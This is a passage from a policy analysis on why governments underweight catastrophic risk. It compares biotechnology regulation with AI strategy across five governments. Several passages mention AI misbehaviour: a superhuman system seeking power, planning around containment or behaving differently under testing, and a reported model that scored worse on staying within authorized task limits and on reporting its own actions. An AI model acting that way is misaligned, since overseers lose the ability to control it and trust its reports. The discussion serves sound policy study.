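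A country's reason to act also depends on how people measure loss. If a pandemic killed the same share of people in every country, India would suffer nearly a fifth of the deaths and the United States about 4%. Measured in lives rather than economic output, India has one of the strongest reasons in the world to act.

### The habit of preparing for accidents

Officials often assign a new danger to whoever handled the last one. Trump and colleagues argue that governments are applying rules to synthetic biology that they wrote for known pathogens, recombinant DNA and genetically modified organisms. A committee that has spent decades checking air filters and waste disposal will naturally ask whether an organism could escape, but it has no procedure for asking who might copy the experiment.

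India is the best example of neglecting misuse, since its 1989 biotechnology rules are strict about preventing organisms from escaping but do not require anyone to assess how they could be misused. The European Commission's 2002 life sciences strategy also neglected misuse, even though it came after the anthrax letters. European officials had also learned from the dispute over genetically modified food to think of risk as a problem of public acceptance, which they could address through consultation and labeling.

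The habit began to weaken when cases such as the mousepox paper and the bird flu dispute did not fit the old categories. But the 2012 American policy on dual-use research still relied on grants for oversight, and by 2020 much work in synthetic biology took place without NIH funding or even the agency's knowledge.

### Another ministry's responsibility

The most innocent explanation is that drafters left catastrophic risk out because other officials were handling it. A ministry of industry has little expertise in weapons, and a security agency may not want to discuss its work in a document meant to attract investors.

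The way American departments have defined biosecurity encourages promotion strategies to leave out catastrophic risk. According to *When Biosecurity Is the Mission, the Bioeconomy Must Become Government’s Strategic Partner*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, the health department (HHS) defines biosecurity as protecting biological agents from theft, loss or misuse. The Defense Department mainly means the safe handling of pathogens in its own laboratories. Someone drafting a plan for biofuels or enzymes could reasonably conclude that biosecurity was someone else's responsibility. CSIS complains that the government has no mechanism for bringing together biosecurity and other priorities when it deals with the biotechnology industry. However, the brief is mainly about getting vaccines and tests from companies in an emergency, so it is only indirect evidence about misuse.

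Researchers can check this explanation more easily than the others, by seeing whether another body has a duty to address the risk. The explanation fits China's biotechnology strategy, because planners could rely on the Biosecurity Law. It also fits the European Union's AI strategy, because the AI Act was already in force when the Commission published its growth plan. It fits the United States in 2012 only in part, because agencies had a duty to review federally funded research but nobody had a similar duty for private research. It doesn't fit India's approach to dual-use research, because no other ministry requires an assessment of misuse.

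Dividing the work can also lead to neglect if every office assumes that another is responsible. A growth ministry may even be deferring to one of the agencies that, according to the American biotechnology commission, treat biosecurity as peripheral.

### The case that the threat was overstated

All six explanations assume that the risk officials left out was serious. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, argue that warnings about terrorists using synthetic biology rested on five misleading assumptions, which they call "myths". Three of these are that synthetic biology lets untrained people engineer organisms, that cheap DNA makes pathogens easy to build, and that terrorists want biological weapons that cause mass casualties. The paper does not deny that there is a threat.

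Their main argument concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working alongside experts and cannot get from a written protocol. Amateur biologists in Manchester found that the hardest part of one basic experiment was getting samples into a gel with a micropipette, and experienced members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn. Student teams in an annual synthetic biology competition failed repeatedly even with professors guiding them. Even the scientists who built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 had to prepare an extract from human cells, a difficult step that their published instructions did not fully convey.

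Buying DNA is also only the first step. In 2014 suppliers routinely made pieces of up to about 3,000 genetic letters, while the poliovirus genome has about 7,400. Someone would have to join several pieces, correct the errors, and then get the result to work as a virus. The history of terrorism partly supports the sceptics, since Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both pursued biological weapons with very limited success.

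In the companion article *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) ask why experts kept repeating the warnings. They suggest that the warnings suited both scientists promoting synthetic biology, who wanted people to believe that it would make engineering life easy, and biosecurity organizations, which needed a threat to justify their work. Neither group had much reason to mention tacit knowledge. The term does not appear in several influential reports that Marris and colleagues checked, including the 2010 bioethics report that the White House cited in its Bioeconomy Blueprint. If this explanation is right, we would expect growth plans to mention misuse but do little about it, as many do.

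On this view, a government that did little may have judged the risk correctly. In 2010, the bioethics commission saw no need for new regulations. British officials wrote that wider access to synthetic DNA might increase the risk slightly, and chose voluntary screening. Both were reasoned positions, whether or not they were right.

The sceptics' argument gives much more reason to doubt the threat from amateurs than the threat from trained insiders and governments, who already have the skills. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, acting alone, sent the 2001 anthrax letters using his employer's resources. The Soviet Union had whole institutes working on biological weapons. These cases are a reason to review dangerous research in professional laboratories, and perhaps to worry less about hobbyists.

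The barriers may also fall. Filippa Lentzos, who helped write both sceptical articles, wrote with Trump and colleagues in 2020 that independent actors still faced significant barriers, but that the level of skill required was falling and oversight bodies were unprepared. This is a forecast, and sceptics can fairly note that forecasters had been predicting easy biology since at least 2003, but a government that waits for proof will write its rules only after someone has succeeded.

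Finally, a small risk can still justify a cheap safeguard. In the invented example, the safeguard is worth its cost to the world if it removes a yearly chance of catastrophe above 0.01%, a tenth of the original figure. For a country that would bear 25% of the loss, the threshold is 0.04%. If sceptics persuaded everyone that the true figure was 0.02%, the safeguard would still save the world an expected $2 billion a year at a cost of $1 billion, but the country would gain only $0.5 billion and decline to fund it. Moderate scepticism can therefore justify one government's inaction without showing that the world should do nothing.

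Scepticism about the risk also does not explain several of the omissions. Officials who had weighed the danger and found it small could have said so in a sentence. Instead, the White House called the ethical and security issues "top priorities" in the 2012 Blueprint before excluding them, and British ministers described "significant" biological risks in 2026 while screening was still voluntary.

### What the cases can tell apart

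Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Case that fits | Case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter-regulator conflict | Lenient decisions by bodies with both jobs | Atomic Energy Commission, 1956 | Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic |
| Concentrated gains, diffuse losses | Safeguards pass when an organized group wants them | American bills on DNA sellers | EU duties on a few large AI developers |
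| Weak political reward | Little money for prevention | US disaster budgets, 1985 to 2004 | British pandemic spending after COVID-19 |
| Competition between states | Weaker rules where rivalry is strongest | The rush to approve reactors in the 1950s | US research ban of 2026 |
| Habit of preparing for accidents | Strict rules on escape, few on misuse | India's 1989 rules | US dual-use policy of 2012 |
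| Division of labor | A binding duty in another document | China's Biosecurity Law | India's missing review of misuse |

If governments neglect misuse because they are used to preparing for accidents, their rules should be strict on accidents and weak on misuse. An industry lobby or a race with China should weaken rules of every kind, including those on accidents. Indian law is strict about accidents in private laboratories but barely covers legitimate research that others could misuse, so a general reluctance to regulate cannot fully explain the gap. If a strategy leaves out a risk because another part of government handles it, outsiders should be able to find the law or agency that does.

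A conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it is visible only in particular decisions, and researchers need a comparison to judge it. The Indian environment ministry's moratorium on a genetically modified eggplant provides a partial comparison, but nobody has published a similar record of what the Department of Biotechnology's committee approves and refuses.

It is much harder to separate the effects of industry pressure, weak political reward and competition between states. All three would lead officials to promise growth, mention safety and avoid expensive duties on domestic companies. Rivalry between the United States and China cannot by itself explain why American rules on federally funded research became stricter between 2022 and 2026, because it was intense throughout that period. But five governments are too few to estimate how much each cause contributed, especially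 when all three were present in most of them.

Records of how officials drafted their plans would be better evidence than the finished texts. For example, the public responses the White House received before writing the 2012 Blueprint would show whether anyone asked for measures against misuse and whether companies objected.

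## How far the biotechnology record applies to AI

The claim that AI strategies are likely to neglect catastrophic risk is an inference from biotechnology. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Governments promote AI under much the same conditions as biotechnology. Growth ministries lead, officials fear rivals, and much of the harm would fall on other countries.
2. In biotechnology, those conditions led governments to give catastrophic risk less weight than their own assessments justified.
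3. Nothing about AI offsets those conditions.
4. Governments will therefore tend to underweight both catastrophic misuse of AI and alignment risk, whoever is in office.

The first premise is mostly true. The second is true of some governments, but nobody can test it for others. The third is wrong as it stands, because AI differs from biotechnology in several ways, some of which make neglect less likely.

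### The shared conditions

Governments combine promotion and oversight in AI at least as much as in biotechnology. The US Commerce Department, India's electronics ministry and the European AI Office all both promote and oversee AI, and Britain and China have similar overlaps. Biotechnology had some overseers that don't promote the industry, such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive and India's environment ministry. The nearest equivalent in AI is the US National Security Agency, but its role covers only hacking.

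Fear of rivals is also at least as strong in AI as in biotechnology. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. But some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

Harm from AI can cross borders as easily as a virus can, but far fewer governments could prevent it at the source. Many countries have laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and India alone has certified 47 at the second-highest level of containment. In contrast, companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models. Because these two countries are large, their governments have more reason to act than a small country's government does, but they also have the most to lose commercially from slowing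 down.

### What the biotechnology record supports

Britain comes closest to giving biological risk too little weight by its own standard, because its ministers call the danger grave but have left DNA screening voluntary. The United States also acted more slowly than its own statements implied it should. China's Biosecurity Law and the European Commission's proposed buyer checks are evidence against such underweighting, but outsiders can't fully judge China or India by their own standards without published risk assessments.

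The biotechnology record therefore supports a narrower prediction than the one the argument depends on. Governments usually acted on misuse, but late, often after an incident, and their rules tended to cover only people they already had some control over, such as grant holders. If the same happened with AI, the rules would be partial and would arrive after the technology had changed.

### The cost of delay

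Delay matters more in AI because capabilities change within months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure this change using a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

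The American gene synthesis policy came 15 months late. At METR's rate, the time horizon of AI systems would grow about eighteenfold in that time, so an equally late AI rule would apply to systems very different from the ones its drafters had tested.

Critics dispute METR's figures more than the direction of the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times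 Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

Both sides may be right, since a model can do well on tasks with checkable answers and badly on messy office work. Slower progress would still be a problem for governments, because useful ability that doubled only once a year would grow about 2.4 times during a 15-month delay. But the length of the software tasks a model can complete doesn't directly measure danger, and the trend is weak evidence of how much a model could help someone make a pathogen.

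### A few companies and no list

Regulators have fewer organizations to watch in frontier AI than in biology. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of a government letter, but a government could not stop work at thousands of biology laboratories that quickly. Regulating AI is still difficult because the companies hold much of the expertise and nearly all the evidence.

Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions.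 In the bird flu dispute of 2012, officials had the opposite problem, because the scientists wanted to publish everything.

AI also has no equivalent of the list of 15 agents and toxins in the 2012 American policy. A developer cannot look up whether a model will be dangerous before training it. Governments use substitutes, such as the European Union's threshold of 10^25 calculations or the American test of hacking ability. The difference from biology has narrowed, since American research policy replaced its list with a description of dangerous outcomes in July 2026. But biologists can often predict which outcome an experiment might produce, while AI developers have to test the model they have built.

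On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after more tests, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set the threshold itself, and another company could set it elsewhere.

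### Public worry

Voters may give politicians more reason to act on AI than they did on dual-use biology. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

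These priorities are nearly the reverse of those in most AI strategies, but politicians can still ignore them safely. Only 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither, so neither party has much of a lead on the issue. Respondents also did not have to choose between safety and cheaper or better products, and "human control" could mean anything from preventing a rogue system to having a person review a loan application.

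The biotechnology record suggests that public worry leads to rules, but mostly on the specific harms people worry about. Europe adopted strict controls on genetically modified food but few on the misuse of research. In AI, public worry has already helped produce rules on harms people can picture, such as virtual partners for minors and fake nude images. A campaign about keeping AI under human control would have to make alignment risk equally concrete to the public.

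### Why misuse and alignment need separate treatment

Security agencies already have a reason to care about AI misuse, because police look for terrorists and intelligence services look for hostile states. An official who warns that a model could help either has colleagues who understand the danger. But no agency has an enemy to pursue when a system develops an aim nobody intended.

Making AI less likely to pursue unintended aims can also make it easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all mental work. If its aims differed from those its designers intended, it might try to take power from people, because power helps with almost any aim. If it faithfully did what its users wanted, they could use it to dominate everyone else. The paper argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly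 raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a malicious user needs a system that reliably follows instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some techniques could avoid this trade-off, and they recommend making systems more robust, developing ways to control AI and, above all, governing it well.

Skeptics dispute the first half of this argument, saying that seeking extreme power has drawbacks and that a moderate amount might serve most aims just as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people, but they claim only that the argument is credible and say that settling it would take extensive evidence. A government ministry that has dealt with misuse cannot assume it has also dealt with alignment.

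The five governments differ in whether anyone is responsible for alignment risk.

| Government | Main bodies handling AI misuse | Body handling alignment risk | Specific legal duty on developers to address alignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department; National Security Agency for hacking | No civilian body named | None in federal law |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | The same regulator, through voluntary frameworks | None |
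| India | Electronics ministry and its AI Safety Institute | None known | None known |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute | None; companies consent to tests |
| European Union | AI Office | AI Office | Yes, for the most capable models |

The suspicion that no ministry is responsible for alignment risk fits the United States and India. It doesn't fit the European Union, and it only partly fits Britain and China, where bodies study the danger or warn about it but can't compel developers to address it. In the European Union, Britain and China, the body that handles alignment also handles misuse. A country where no one is responsible for alignment risk could therefore add loss of control to the responsibilities of an office that already tests models, instead of creating a new agency.

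Alignment risk has a partial counterpart in biology, the laboratory accident. Nobody intends harm in either case, and developers contain a system under test somewhat as biologists contain a microbe. But an AI system might plan around its containment or behave differently during testing, which a microbe cannot do. Laboratories also try to keep their pathogens contained, whereas AI companies usually want as many customers as possible to use their models.

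Governments regulated unintended harm from biotechnology strictly and misuse weakly. The United States has done the reverse with AI, where its strongest actions have concerned hacking. In both cases, though, governments gave a new danger to existing bodies. In the 1970s these were committees used to preventing infections, and in 2026 they were cyber agencies and an export control office. The bodies handling AI have experience relevant to misuse but not to alignment risk, so the biotechnology record gives more reason to expect neglect of alignment than of misuse.

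### How experts rank the two risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries to judge 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers, and ran three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The "catastrophic" level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

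The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether people misuse them or the system itself causes the harm.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With pragmatic, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
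| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

A government that followed these experts would put misuse somewhat ahead of alignment but would still address alignment. The experts' figures for the two differ by about four percentage points, a much smaller gap than in American or Indian policy. That difference may also be smaller than the uncertainty, since the interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

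The survey would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion as catastrophic even if it killed nobody, so 21% is not the experts' estimate of the chance of mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The survey's ranking is probably more reliable than its percentages, although the experts disagreed sharply about misalignment, for which there are no past disasters to calibrate against.

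No government made these estimates, so they also cannot establish that a government is underweighting a risk by its own standard. However, they show that officials could get an assessment of alignment risk within a few months if they asked for one.

The experts gave primary responsibility for most of the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other standard-setters. They judged users and the public most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues warn that both developers and standard-setters may become less effective at managing the risks at the same time, because competition gives developers a reason to press officials for looser rules.

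### Can companies fill the gap?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Astra did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one on staying within the limits of an authorized task and the other on how it reported what it had done.

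These are modest alignment failures, and no American federal rule required OpenAI to act on them. The decision is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch over alignment. European law may have played a part, since OpenAI had signed the code of practice under which developers should not release a model whose risks remain unacceptable. But the press accounts describe the standards as OpenAI's own.

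OpenAI also judged whether the model met those standards, and could lower them. The delay was short, as a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Withholding a model from customers also does not remove the danger inside the company, where employees may still run it. OpenAI recognized that models can be dangerous before release in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated the same day. The paper argued that structured safety documentation should be required before a certain kind of frontier training run continues, but presented its own version as early guidelines.

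In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI has since called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. It argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models had hurt it competitively. Its proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate at each new threshold, but it leaves open where the first threshold should be and how to pass it.

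Large DNA suppliers similarly began with voluntary screening and later asked Congress for a law. Like that screening, OpenAI's decision did some good. It protected people from one model for a while, but it did not limit what other developers could release.

Outside evaluators could make company decisions easier to trust. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI set up the pilot itself, and a developer with more to hide could decline to have one.

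### Remedies that biology has tried

Biology offers little direct evidence for a separate regulator as a remedy, because none of the five governments has created an independent body to review research for deliberate misuse. Britain's Health and Safety Executive is independent but looks mainly for accidents, which suggests that independence is not enough if a regulator's legal mandate focuses on the wrong danger. An AI regulator would help most with alignment if its statute named loss of control as a risk. It would also have to recruit from the companies it supervised, since many of the specialists work there.

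American officials have relied on conditions attached to public funding more than on any other tool, and these conditions covered much of the riskiest biology because the NIH was paying for it. They would do much less in AI, where the leading developers pay for their own training. Governments could attach conditions to other things AI companies want from them, such as contracts and access to public computing centers. India, Britain and the European Union are expanding public computing. A requirement to test for loss of control before using public computing would affect universities and start-ups more than the leading developers, while a purchasing rule could apply to any developer that wanted government business.

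Duties on suppliers transfer best to AI, at least for preventing misuse. Checking DNA orders is a specific task, large suppliers accept it, and officials have been able to tighten the requirements in steps. This is evidence that such duties are politically possible, but not that they stop attacks, because neither the new American rules nor the European ones are fully in force. An AI company that runs its own models can also verify customers and refuse dangerous requests. But someone could split a project among several suppliers, as with DNA, and a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot screen the people who use them. Checking customers also does not address alignment. For that, the duty has to cover how a developer trains and tests its models, as the European AI Act does in part.

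Governments have often missed their own deadlines, as American officials did with both biosafety and gene synthesis. The 2024 gene synthesis framework is a better precedent because officials scheduled a stricter screening threshold for October 2026, so the change did not depend on someone finishing a new policy. AI rules could also set fixed review dates, with stricter testing taking effect automatically unless officials completed a review. Because AI changes quickly, the trigger might be a measured ability as well as a date. Legislators can still postpone scheduled rules, as the European Union did with its rules on high-risk AI just before they were due to start.

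### Evidence against the structural claim

Some evidence already counts against the strongest version of the claim, which is that governments will neglect these risks whoever is in office. American policy changed sharply when Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, even though the rivalry with China and the pressure for growth stayed much the same. The European Union promoted AI while also requiring developers to address the risk of losing control of it. Few of those developers are European, so an order from the AI Office for a European company to withdraw a leading model would be stronger evidence against the claim.

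A British or American law requiring developers to test for loss of control would count against the claim that governments promoting AI underweight alignment risk, especially if legislators passed it without a disaster to prompt them. Sustained public spending on alignment research that grew as fast as spending on AI promotion would also count against the claim. A government that carefully assessed alignment risk and found it to be low would not be underweighting it.

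If fear of rivals causes the neglect, governments outside the race, with no frontier developers, should write about alignment risks more freely. But Iluobe and Selvan found that African strategies also gave these risks little attention, which suggests that unfamiliarity or a shortage of specialists may explain part of the omission. In that case, strategies should improve as officials learn more, even if the race continues.
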